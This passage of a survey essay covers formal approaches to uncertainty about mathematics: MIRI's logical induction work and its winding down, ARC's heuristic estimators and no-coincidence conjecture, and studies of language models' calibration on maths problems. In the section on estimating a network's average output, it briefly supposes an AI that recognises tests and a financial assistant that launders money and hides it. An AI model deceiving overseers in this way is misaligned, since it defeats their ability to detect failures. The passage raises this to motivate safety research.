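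Demski also returned to the question of what would happen if an agent acted differently. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he argues that an agent's estimate of what an action would lead to should equal its expectation conditional on taking that action, because otherwise a bookie can make a Dutch book against it. But an agent that simply uses the conditional expectation fails at a problem called Troll Bridge.

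The agent gains 10 points by crossing a bridge and 0 by staying where it is. A troll will blow up the bridge, at a cost of 10 points, but only if the agent crosses because its axioms are inconsistent. It seems obvious that the agent should cross, yet it can reason as follows:

1. Suppose I can prove that crossing will cost me 10 points.
2. If I cross anyway, I must also have proved something that contradicts this, so my axioms are inconsistent.
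3. The troll will then blow up the bridge, and crossing will indeed cost me 10 points.
4. So if I can prove that crossing will cost me 10 points, it is true.

The logician Martin Löb showed that if axioms prove "if this claim is provable, then it is true", they also prove the claim itself. The agent therefore proves that it will lose 10 points if it crosses, so it does not cross.

Demski proposed keeping the two kinds of estimate separate, so that they agree in every real situation but can differ inside a hypothetical argument like this one. He considered the problem of counterfactuals "mostly settled", apart from some mathematics. But he had not constructed a decision theory that works this way, and he wrote that none of his proposals would deal with problems like Garrabrant's second obstacle.

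### What happened to MIRI's programme

MIRI used to rate its yearly progress from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). It rated logical uncertainty jointly with the problem of how an agent can learn about a world that contains the agent, giving them a 5 for both 2015 and 2016 and a 2 for 2017. Garrabrant predicted a 3 for 2018. The ratings depended mostly on each year's best result, so a drop after logical induction was to be expected. Decision theory got a 3 every year from 2015 to 2017.

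*2018 Update* (Soares, November 2018) describes new research directions that MIRI had started the previous year, which relied more on writing software. One aim was to find new foundations for optimisation, as an alternative to the gradient descent used to train neural networks. MIRI did not plan to publish the details any time soon. The older theoretical problems remained "a major focus", and Soares expected that people who weren't excited by logical inductors wouldn't be excited by the new work either. He wrote that logical inductors give "at least a clue" about why people say "probably" in mathematics, but are "not a full answer" to how such reasoning works.

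Two years later Soares announced that the project had "largely failed", referring to the undisclosed directions from 2017 and not to logical induction. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, no longer had enough hope in those directions to make them their main focus. He said this was partly because the work was going too slowly, given how soon he thought human-level AI might arrive. MIRI's staff later explained that the organisation was not scaling back its older theoretical work in the same way.

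That work did not grow, though. In its early 2024 strategy statement, MIRI said that its Agent Foundations team, which included Garrabrant and Demski, had stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, and that it had not tried to expand the team. In 2023 MIRI had turned to policy and public communication because it thought AI alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and because the release of ChatGPT had made politicians and the public more willing to listen. Soares and Yudkowsky now thought that people should find ways to become smarter before attempting the technical problem at all.

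MIRI (2024) announced in its June newsletter that the Agent Foundations team was leaving. The leadership had considered changing the team's focus or sponsoring it as an independent group but "decided that parting ways made the most sense". Garrabrant and his colleagues became independent researchers. A new organisation, AFFINE, applied for money on behalf of several of them but received relatively little.

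In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote that he had been out of a job for over a month and had not yet secured funding. He intended to continue much the same research, particularly on when an agent can trust a successor at least as intelligent as itself. This kind of trust is close to the self-trust that logical inductors have in a limited form. He also wanted to work more openly, because he thought secrecy had slowed MIRI's research significantly by cutting it off from outside feedback.

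Interest in logical induction continued. LessWrong's index of posts on the subject includes two long introductions, one from 2021 and one from 2022 for software engineers. It also lists two posts by Demski from November 2025 called "Market Logic". Its only entry from 2026 is an essay about the economy. But the index omits the 2023 theory of bounded inductive rationality, so it is a poor measure of how much research appeared elsewhere. Work on heuristic estimators, which estimate mathematical quantities from incomplete arguments, also began outside MIRI in these years.

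### Solved, stuck or abandoned

The 2016 paper's progress on the main problem may partly explain the slowdown, since Garrabrant had combined MIRI's two earlier partial answers. Demski's description of "Radical Probabilism" also suggests that some of the later work aimed to understand this result rather than replace it. But the people involved did not think they were finished. MIRI's 2018 plans still listed logical uncertainty as a central example of an open problem, and Soares's "not a full answer" remark came more than two years after the paper.

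There is better evidence that the remaining problems were too hard. Garrabrant identified both obstacles within eight months of the paper's publication. Work on the first made real progress, including a decision theory under which an agent cannot ignore the $10 forever. Demski later described the second as still unsolved. MIRI's leaders may well have had such difficulties in mind in 2024, although the reason they gave was more general. Rob Bensinger, a long-time MIRI employee, explained in the discussion of the June newsletter that the leadership "didn't have enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations in particular" to keep supporting it. He still thought it was good that the research existed.

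The third explanation is that attention and money moved to trained models, the neural networks behind systems like ChatGPT. A loss of funding can't explain the early part of the slowdown. In 2020 MIRI received about $6.4 million, most of it from Open Philanthropy, and felt secure enough to skip its usual winter fundraiser. MIRI's researchers also didn't leave logical induction to study trained models. The 2017 research directions were an attempt to find an alternative to such models, and in 2023 MIRI shifted towards policy.

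Trained models did matter in another way, because they led MIRI to expect dangerous AI sooner. In 2018 Soares was already citing the speed of machine learning progress as a reason for haste, and MIRI later wrote that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had made some of its staff even more pessimistic. A theory that might take decades to develop is much less attractive to people who expect dangerous AI within ten years. The hard problems and the short deadline together probably did more to end the programme than either would have alone, though no one at MIRI put it in quite these terms.

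Lack of money became a more plausible explanation after 2024, when the researchers had to raise their own funding. MIRI's loss of hope may have made fundraising harder. One researcher whom MIRI had previously supported argued that when MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed. That conclusion doesn't follow, since MIRI's leaders had also given up on most other technical approaches to AI alignment.

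## Heuristic estimates of mathematical quantities, 2022 to 2026

A second formal approach to uncertainty about mathematics began after language models had arrived. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) proposed it in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, published in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. All three worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for ways to check whether powerful AI systems are safe. Christiano had worked on logical uncertainty in 2014. In the 2022 paper, the three considered how to get a numerical estimate from a particular argument that falls short of a proof, and set aside the problem of giving a credence to every sentence of arithmetic.

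### Twin primes

Mathematicians already do this informally. A number near one million is prime with a chance of about 1 in 13.8, because the natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8. If "n is prime" and "n + 2 is prime" had nothing to do with each other, the chance of both would be

1/13.8 × 1/13.8 ≈ 0.52%.

Under the presumption of independence, someone who has probability estimates for two events, and knows nothing about how they are related, multiplies the estimates. She should revise this default result when she notices a relation.

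In this case there are several. If n is a prime above 2, then n + 2 is odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a random number. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. For two unrelated numbers, the chance that neither is a multiple of 3 is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. But n and n + 2 are never both multiples of 3, so the multiples of 3 spoil two cases out of three and the chance is only 1/3, a quarter less. The corrections for 5, 7 and larger primes quickly become small:

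2 × 3/4 × 15/16 × 35/36 × … ≈ 1.32

The estimate therefore rises to about 0.69%, or about 69 such pairs among 10,000 numbers near a million instead of 52. A well-known conjecture of Hardy and Littlewood implies that no further correction matters for very large numbers. The conjecture seems to agree with the data, but proving it would be extremely difficult.

The same reasoning gives the twin prime conjecture a probability of 1, because the expected number of pairs grows without limit. This seems overconfident for an unproved claim. For n and n + 1, we would again start with 0.52% and conclude with probability 1 that there are infinitely many prime pairs, until we noticed that one of the two numbers is always even. Christiano and colleagues accept this limitation. Their probabilities cover only chance, such as the possibility that a short stretch of numbers happens to contain no pairs, and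 leave out the possibility that someone will notice a relation that overturns the estimate.

Because Fermat's last theorem has been proved, it can be used to check whether refining such an estimate brings it closer to the truth. For fourth powers, the presumption of independence gives a 2.8% chance that a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ has any solution in positive whole numbers. Checking one small case by hand lowers this to 2.3%. Multiplying a solution by a whole number gives a larger one, so counting only solutions without a common factor lowers the estimate to 1.4%. Two finer corrections then raise it to 1.7% and 2.2%, although the equation has no solutions.

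For cubes, the first estimate is badly wrong. It gives a probability of 1 that a solution exists, with about three expected among numbers up to a million, but there are none. The estimate fails because it ignores a formula that turns any solution into a larger one. Every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. Taking this into account lowers the probability from 1 to 0.

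### What a heuristic estimator should do

Christiano and colleagues wanted a program, which they called a heuristic estimator, to make such revisions by rule. It takes a formal description of a number and a set of arguments, and outputs a best guess at the number in light of those arguments. Like a proof checker, it relies on somebody else to find the arguments, but it always gives an answer, while a proof checker needs a complete proof.

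*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of estimating the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point of √101, √102, and so on up to √120. Before any are calculated, each of the twenty digits has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate should be 90. An argument that the first digit is a 5 should change the estimate to 90.5, and an argument that the second is a 4 should change it back to 90. After all twenty arguments, the estimate should be 78, the exact sum.

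The 2022 paper lists six properties that an estimator should have:

- If the description is simply a number, such as 2, the estimate is that number.
- The estimate for a sum is the sum of the estimates, and doubling a quantity doubles its estimate. This is linearity.
- A proof that a quantity is at least 0 can serve as an argument, after which the estimate is never negative. This is respect for proofs.
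- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Neither does repeating the arguments or changing their order.
- If no argument relates two quantities, the estimate for their product is the product of their estimates.

The paper reported that no known estimator had all six. It deliberately left out a seventh, that a valid argument should always bring the estimate closer to the truth. Suppose A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, and the estimate for their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 should raise the estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, so the proof has moved the estimate further from the truth. Someone who picks arguments to mislead will usually succeed, much as someone who picks theorems can manipulate the credences of a trollable reasoner.

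Heuristic estimation is hard even in simple cases. One example is a small circuit with three random input bits, whose last gate outputs 1 if exactly one of two earlier gates does. Presuming independence throughout gives each earlier gate a 3/8 chance of outputting 1, so the estimate for the last gate is 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64, or about 47%. The true probability is 25%, because the two earlier gates share an input and so usually agree. An estimator can do better by tracking such correlations, but the best general version in the 2022 paper often gives probabilities below 0 or above 1.

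### Properties that conflict

There is a reason for those impossible probabilities. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, his doctoral thesis, proved that no fast estimator for circuits can combine linearity, respect for proofs and estimates that always lie between 0 and 1, unless a standard assumption about the difficulty of counting problems is false. His proof takes logical formulas made of k clauses. Each clause joins three variables with "or", and any variable in it may have a "not" in front. Now choose all the truth values and all the "nots" at random:

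1. Each clause comes out true with probability 7/8, so the whole formula is true with probability (7/8)^k. This has a short proof, which the estimator must respect.
2. Any choice that breaks a clause makes the formula false. Short proofs show that the average over all choices that break a given clause in a given way is 0. Since no estimate can be negative, the estimate for each of these choices must be exactly 0.
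3. All the other choices make the formula true. Their estimates can't exceed 1, but they have to bring the overall average up to (7/8)^k, so each must be exactly 1.
4. The estimator is therefore right about every single choice. By linearity, it also gives the exact fraction of truth values that satisfy any particular formula.

Computer scientists believe that no fast program can count solutions exactly. Yet a few modest laws require the estimator to give the exact count without enough time to compute it, as coherence does with the digits of pi.

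Neyman constructed a fast estimator that satisfies linearity and respect for proofs, but its estimates are largely arbitrary because it picks any numbers consistent with what the arguments have proved. Picking the centre of the permitted range seems more principled, but it lets irrelevant facts change the estimates. Given three circuits and no information about them, an estimator that picks the centre assigns each a probability of 1/2. If it is also given the inequalities that relate any three circuits to a fourth, which outputs 1 when they all do, its estimate for the first rises to 14/25. These inequalities hold for all circuits, so they are not evidence about the first one. Neyman wrote that he was not convinced he had found the right properties to require.

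Christiano, Hilton and colleagues tried a different property, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. In the example with square roots, an estimator given only the first argument produces an estimate of 90.5, so its estimate of what it would answer after the second argument should also be 90.5. Logical inductors meet a similar condition in the long run. However, a heuristic estimator can too easily meet the condition by cheating, detecting questions about its own future answers and returning its present one.

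They therefore considered a stricter test, which requires the errors to average zero over a range of similar problems and to be uncorrelated with the simpler estimates that went into the answer. This test is hard to meet when the estimator has to combine two arguments. The obvious method is a weighted sum, but the right weights depend on how strongly the two estimates are correlated. Even for one of the simplest hard problems, estimating the average product of several related random numbers, calculating that correlation can be as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. In another problem the weights were available, but the combined estimate was sometimes negative for a quantity that can't be negative. They concluded that this approach was unlikely to succeed, and left open whether any other would.

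### The no-coincidence conjecture

All this work assumes that there are good arguments to find. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has defended that assumption as a general principle that outrageous coincidences in mathematics have reasons. For example, if 11% of the digits of pi were 3s, we would expect an explanation, though perhaps not a proof.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, from 2025, turns this into an exact conjecture about reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs. For example, a circuit that turns 30 bits into 30 bits might have the property that no input ending in ten 0s gives an output ending in ten 0s. About a million inputs end in ten 0s. If the circuit scrambled them at random, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten 0s, so we would expect about 1,024 such cases,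 and the chance of none would be about 1 in 10^445. Yet some circuits have this property for a simple reason, such as one that flips every bit and so turns the ten 0s into ten 1s.

The conjecture applies to circuits of every size, with a third of the bits in place of the ten. It claims that there is a fast checking program, which reads a circuit and a short hint, such that:

- for every circuit with the property, some hint makes the program accept;
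- for 99% of random circuits, no hint does.

The hint can be weaker than a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves the first third of its bits alone and scrambles the rest without any pattern. We would then expect only one case that breaks the property, so the chance of none is about 37%. The checking program has to accept this structure as a good enough reason, even though most such circuits lack the property. With 100% in place of 99%, the conjecture would mean that every circuit with the property has a short proof of it. This is equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists think is false.

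ARC cares about this because a trained neural network performs well on its training data, which would be an outrageous coincidence in a random network. If the conjecture is false, ARC might lose confidence that trained networks have the kind of explanation it wants, and change direction. Researchers it had spoken to disagreed about the underlying intuition. In *refuting NCP*, a set of personal notes, the sceptic awestover expects the principle to hold for many compressible systems for "dumb reasons" but not in general. Some facts may have no explanation shorter than the full calculation, in which case a fast estimator would have no short explanation to use.

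ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of set theory, so the best support for it would be a checking program that seems to work. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) proposed also testing it on neural networks. They showed that very wide networks with random weights give nearly independent outputs for different inputs if the function each neuron applies averages to zero. Such networks could be used in place of the random circuits.

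### Estimating a network's average output

ARC's practical interest is in rare failures. The usual way to find out how often a network fails is to run it on many random inputs and count the failures. A failure that happens once in a billion inputs will almost certainly not appear in a million tests, and training on random examples won't remove a failure that never comes up. A capable system might also recognise a test. Neyman describes a financial assistant that is rewarded for making a profit, which it could do through good trades or through money laundering that it covers up. We might not be able to tell which from its results alone, but we might with an estimator that worked from the network's internal structure.

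In 2025 ARC narrowed its goal to beating random sampling at estimating what a network does. *ARC progress update* (2025) credits this change with most of the year's progress. Jacob Hilton of ARC described earlier tests on small language models in a talk, *Low probability estimation* (2025). Methods that used the models' internals estimated the chance of a rare output better than plain sampling did, but importance sampling, which concentrates on inputs likely to produce that output, did better still. After these tests, ARC moved to a simpler case.

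*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result so far. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a basic neural network in which each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple function, such as replacing negative numbers with 0. Given one particular network with random weights, the task is to estimate its average output over random inputs without running it on any of them.

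Their method passes a summary of the neurons' values from each layer of the network to the next. The summary includes each neuron's average and the covariances, which measure how pairs of neurons vary together. It can also include higher-order terms, called cumulants, for relations among three or more values. These are all zero if the values follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. The method tracks terms up to a chosen order and largely ignores the rest, which generalizes the presumption of independence. This works well in a wide random network because most relations between different neurons are weak.

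If each layer has n neurons and the average squared error should be about ε², sampling needs about 1/ε² runs of about n² steps each, or n²/ε² steps in total. Wu and colleagues proved that their best method needs only about n/ε² steps. The proof covers networks with a fixed number of layers and a restricted class of neuron functions, and only applies when the required error is small enough. It also ignores constant factors, which grow with depth, so the experiments matter more for networks of realistic size.

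They tested networks with 256 neurons per layer and used about 17 billion samples per network to find the true averages. For the same number of arithmetic operations, their best methods had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling with two hidden layers, and about 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight hidden layers, the methods did worse than sampling once they tracked terms up to the fourth order. The practical advantage is smaller for now, because the present software spends most of its running time on steps that this comparison doesn't count.

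The results for rare events are closer to what ARC wants. One test estimated how often a neuron's value would exceed a high threshold. Sampling with 5,695 inputs is worse than guessing zero if the true probability is below 1 in 5,695. With similar computation, the new method had a typical error of under 30% for probabilities a hundred times lower, or about 1 in 570,000. It was more accurate than every method it was compared with until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower.

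Random networks do nothing useful, however, and training creates structure that the method ignores. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, and it learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. One possible reason is that the guarantees no longer hold once training has changed the weights. For fully trained networks, they expect to need information about how training produced the weights, so that the estimator can treat part of each network as structure and the rest as random. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the plan to a proof by induction, in which random networks are part of the base case and trained networks are the much harder inductive step.

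They also conjecture that an estimator of this kind can match any other method if it has enough information about how the network came about. For example, one could then estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without having them play. They call the conjecture bold, which is fair, since the evidence comes from untrained networks.

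### Compared with logical induction

The two approaches differ most in when one can judge them. A logical inductor has guarantees only for the long run, while an estimator has to give a sensible answer now, from the arguments it already has. Wu and colleagues' theorem is also about a limit, as networks grow ever wider, and it covers the average over random networks instead of each one. But it relates error to computing time, and they could measure both at a width of 256.

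The approaches also differ in how an argument changes an estimate. A logical inductor would not automatically change its credence in the twin prime conjecture when given the argument from independence. As the 2022 paper points out, it would learn to trust such arguments only after they had made good predictions. In a heuristic estimator, the argument itself changes the estimate, and one can identify which argument was responsible. This seems closer to how mathematicians justify their guesses, and to what Corfield found missing from logical induction.

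A heuristic estimator doesn't settle how much Zhang's theorem should raise our confidence in the twin prime conjecture. The argument from independence already gives the conjecture a probability of 1, which no theorem can raise. Zhang's theorem might reduce the worry that the argument has missed something, but the estimator's probabilities leave that worry out. A logical inductor is non-dogmatic, so its limiting credence in the conjecture would have to stay below 1, leaving room for that worry, unless its axioms prove the conjecture.

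Heuristic estimation has gone further in practice than logical induction, but on a much narrower problem. A logical inductor covers every sentence of its language but is far too slow to use. Wu and colleagues' method runs on an ordinary computer and beats the standard alternative, but only for one kind of quantity in one kind of network. Nobody has yet built the general estimator that the 2022 paper called for. The paper also mentions that one could get something similar by training a neural network to predict whether mathematical statements are true. Christiano, Neyman and Xu thought such a network might eventually become a good heuristic estimator, but they wanted to understand what it would have learned.

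## Language models' confidence in mathematical claims, and the argument that it is enough

Language models already make predictions of roughly this kind. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When someone asks it whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, it computes a probability for every possible next token, including "yes" and "no". Its developers don't first have to decide what the probability of a mathematical claim means.

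### Getting a probability from a model

For a yes-or-no question, one can treat the model's probability of "yes" as its credence. Open questions are harder, because the same answer can take many forms. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that might answer "Paris" or "It's Paris". The probability of either string is a poor measure of how sure the model is of the answer.

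One way round this is to let the model answer first, then ask it whether the answer is true and read the probability it gives the token "True". *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) uses this method and a simpler one, in which the model writes a percentage. Asked for 952 − 55, it might write "897" and then "61%", which is in effect its credence that 952 − 55 = 897.

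A third method is to ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears. If 35 of 50 sampled answers are "12", the model's confidence in 12 is 70%. Researchers can also train a probe, a small predictor that uses the network's internal state to estimate the chance that an answer is right. Training a probe requires answers already marked right or wrong.

These numbers can differ widely. After a model has written a page of reasoning towards 12, the probability it assigns to the token "12" is close to 1, even if the reasoning is wrong. Timing also matters because, according to *CALIBER* (2026), a model's confidence before it starts thinking is about whether it can solve the question, while its confidence afterwards is about whether one particular answer is correct.

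All of this is logical uncertainty in the sense used so far. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that once a model has given an answer, the objective probability that the answer is correct is 0 or 1, but a predictor with limited computing power may still be uncertain.

### Why predicting text rewards calibration

Training adjusts the network to reduce its log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that some event happens 10% of the time. A model that always gives it a probability of 0.1 has an expected loss of

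−0.1 × ln 0.1 − 0.9 × ln 0.9 ≈ 0.325.

The expected loss is 0.693 for a forecast of 0.5 and 0.470 for a forecast of 0.01. It is lowest for a forecast of 0.1. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasting the true probability gives the best expected score. A model that can neither remember nor calculate the digits of pi it has to predict therefore does best by giving each possible digit a probability of about 10%. A logical inductor would eventually do the same for digits that no efficient method can predict.

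Nakkiran and colleagues extended this reasoning from tokens to whole answers. Suppose a model is 70% confident in its top answer to each of a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. Lowering its confidence to 60% on those questions would reduce its expected log loss on whether the answer is right from 0.696 to 0.673. They proved that a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss.

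They then assume, with partial arguments, that training finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. If so, a model that has only learned to predict text should be nearly calibrated wherever such adjustments are easy. But to make one, the model needs an estimate, before it starts writing, of how likely it is to end up with each answer. It may have this estimate for the capital of France, but usually not for a problem that takes a page of working. The theory therefore predicts calibration when models answer at once, and makes no such prediction when they reason first.

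Predicting text is also different from judging truth. The text after a textbook exercise is usually the right answer, so a model that predicts the text well will usually get the answer right. But nobody has written down the answer to an open conjecture, so a model's credence in one has to come from generalising, and log loss never corrects it directly.

### How later training can disturb it

Developers usually continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The reward may come from human ratings or an automatic check of the answer.

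If a check gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. The reward doesn't depend on the confidence the model states, so it doesn't discourage the model from stating 99%. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that human ratings can lead models to adjust their confidence to agree with the user. It also cites a finding that models trained to follow instructions are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from the user.

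Damani and colleagues tried to repair the reward. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the confidence the model states. Their reward is

c − (q − c)².

If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, where it is p². So the model maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right.

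Other proper scoring rules can fail here. If log loss replaced the squared error, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193 on average, even with perfectly calibrated confidence. An answer that is certainly wrong, with a stated confidence of 0%, would score 0, so the model could do better by deliberately giving such answers.

### Early experiments

Lin and colleagues tested GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on CalibratedMath, their suite of 21 kinds of arithmetic problem. They trained the model to state its confidence as a percentage, using about 10,000 of its own answers to addition and subtraction problems. The target for each answer was GPT-3's success rate on problems of that type. This is close to Savage's idea that credences should follow the frequency of truth among similar claims, and it has the same weakness. The target for "10 × 10 = 100" would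 be low, even though the problem is easy, because GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong.

They then tested GPT-3 on different problems, including a set where each question had several correct answers, such as naming a prime below 208. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always saying 50% gives 0.25. On the questions with several correct answers, the stated percentages scored 0.22, compared with 0.37 for the probability of the answer's tokens and 0.34 for a method that always gave one fixed number. On multiplication and division, the stated percentages scored 0.155, no better than the fixed number, while the token probabilities scored 0.104. GPT-3 had learned something about its own reliability that carried over to new problems, but how well it carried over depended heavily on the problems.

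Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested broader questions of self-knowledge on models from the AI company Anthropic with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models were well calibrated on many multiple-choice questions when the options were labelled with letters. On tasks that included arithmetic and school-level word problems, the models could also judge whether their own answers were true, and did so better after seeing several other answers they had produced. Calibration was good when the prompt contained worked examples but worse without them.

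They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. A predictor trained only on trivia could partly tell which maths problems a model would solve, but its probabilities on those problems were poorly calibrated. A good hint for solving a word problem raised the predicted chance of success, and the predictor also responded sensibly to misleading hints. This roughly resembles how a heuristic estimator should respond to an argument, though the estimate was about the model's own success and no one could say which rule produced it.

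OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 is often cited for the claim that later training harms calibration, even when the answers become more accurate. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), by researchers at Microsoft and OpenAI, tested the model on medical exam questions. It found that answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for the older GPT-3.5. This was a large improvement, but the questions were multiple-choice and outside mathematics.

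Kadavath and colleagues had found that their models looked miscalibrated after training on human ratings, but that adjusting a single number, the temperature, made them fairly well calibrated on several tests. Changing the temperature makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme.

### Models that reason before answering

Newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which makes them much better at mathematics. Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia questions and two sets of maths problems. They measured a model's confidence by the agreement among 50 answers sampled for each question. Models that had only learned to predict text were well calibrated when they answered immediately, even on maths, and the small ones were about as well calibrated as the large ones.

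Reasoning before answering improved the same models' answers on maths but broke the mechanism that had kept their confidence calibrated. They became unexpectedly underconfident on the school-level problems, where the most common answer was almost always right but the samples agreed on it only weakly. Models with later training were also underconfident on these problems when they reasoned, but were overconfident on harder, competition-style ones.

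Damani and colleagues used stated percentages instead. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on maths, one with the usual reward for right answers and the other with their own reward. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. The ranking score in the table is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.50 is no better than a coin toss.

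| Training after text prediction | Maths answers right | Calibration error on maths | Ranking score on maths | Calibration error on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Usual reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Reward that includes confidence | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

The apparent improvement in calibration on maths under the usual reward is misleading. A model that always claimed to be 100% sure and was right 72.9% of the time would have an error of 0.27, almost the same as in the second row. The ranking score confirms that the percentages given by the model trained with the usual reward carried no useful information about which answers were right. With the new reward, the model lost almost no accuracy and its percentages became informative, though they were still well off on other subjects.

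The first row also seems to conflict with Nakkiran and colleagues, who found models of this kind well calibrated, but the two groups measured different things. Log loss rewards a model for the probabilities it gives to possible answers, whereas a percentage that the model writes down is just more text, and pretraining teaches it only to write the sort of percentage that people write.

Results for the large commercial models are mixed. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on filling gaps in proofs and found none well calibrated. The best calibrated, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, had calibration errors of 0.12 or 0.13. At the highest confidence level the error was under 0.01 for GPT-5.2 and 0.05 for Claude, so a user could take those two seriously when they reported near-certainty. Gemini 3 was second best at the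 task but had a calibration error of 0.27, which suggests that a model can be good at proofs without being well calibrated.

More thinking doesn't reliably help either. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which isn't specifically about maths, gives GPT-5 a Brier score of 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared models' confidence estimates before and after solving a problem. The later estimates were often better, but on logic problems Claude Sonnet 4.6's calibration error rose from 0.34 to 0.47, and it became worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Reasoning can apparently make a model more confident in a wrong answer. According to Damani and colleagues, *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had already found that deeper reasoning can make models even more overconfident, although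 asking a model to reflect on its own reasoning sometimes helped.

### Confidence about open problems

Nearly all of these experiments used questions whose answers somebody already knew, but Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) used open ones in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* In August 2026 they had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, which combines geometry with differential equations. Each had to be one that the model gave itself at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving in one or two focused sessions, and the model stated a probability for each. Over the next three weeks, copies of the model tried to solve them using software and the research literature.

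The researchers excluded 13 problems, mostly because they were already solved or badly stated. On the remaining 87, the average stated chance of success was 61.7%, which would mean about 54 solutions. The model solved nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, so a constant forecast of 50% would have scored better.

The model's estimates were more useful for ranking problems than as literal probabilities. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time. According to Khaitan and colleagues, high estimates often reflected real structure that the model could use, but the model repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction of the problem for a full proof.

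The design probably made the model look more overconfident than it would on an ordinary list. The model chose the problems by its own estimates, and if those estimates are noisy, the highest ones will tend to be too high. The result is still evidence of overconfidence, because a well-calibrated forecaster could choose its own problems and still solve about 60% of those it rated at 60%. But nine successes in one field are too few to support precise conclusions about how the model would do elsewhere.

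The same family of models is overconfident on easier questions. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models that look up evidence to answer questions. GPT-5.6 Sol typically stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the half of the test where the evidence wasn't buried, so a strong model need not be this overconfident.

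The chance a model gives of resolving a conjecture is different from its credence that the conjecture is true. A mathematician might be 90% sure of settling a question within a week and have no idea which way it will go. Khaitan and colleagues asked only about success, so their experiment tests how well a model can predict whether its own research will succeed. It doesn't test whether the model's credence in, say, the twin prime conjecture is reasonable.

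### The argument that the theory is unnecessary

Some people may conclude from these results that language models have made the formal problem moot. No one seems to have published the full argument, and the researchers whose results support it don't draw that conclusion, so the version below is a reconstruction.

MIRI had a standard for good credences but no usable method for producing them, and a logical inductor's guarantees allow it to be wrong about everything for the first trillion days. Language models give a probability for any mathematical claim in seconds or minutes, though nobody derived them from a standard. Anyone with a few hundred solved problems can measure how far off those probabilities are.

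If a model's error is too large, its developers can change the reward, as Damani and colleagues did, or rescale the probabilities afterwards. Neither fix requires traders or plausible worlds. Models are also trained on far more mathematics than any person has read, so they may have acquired a sense of which analogies to trust, which Corfield thought an algorithm like MIRI's would lack. Their answers usually improve when they reason for longer, as one would want when uncertainty comes from not having reasoned enough.

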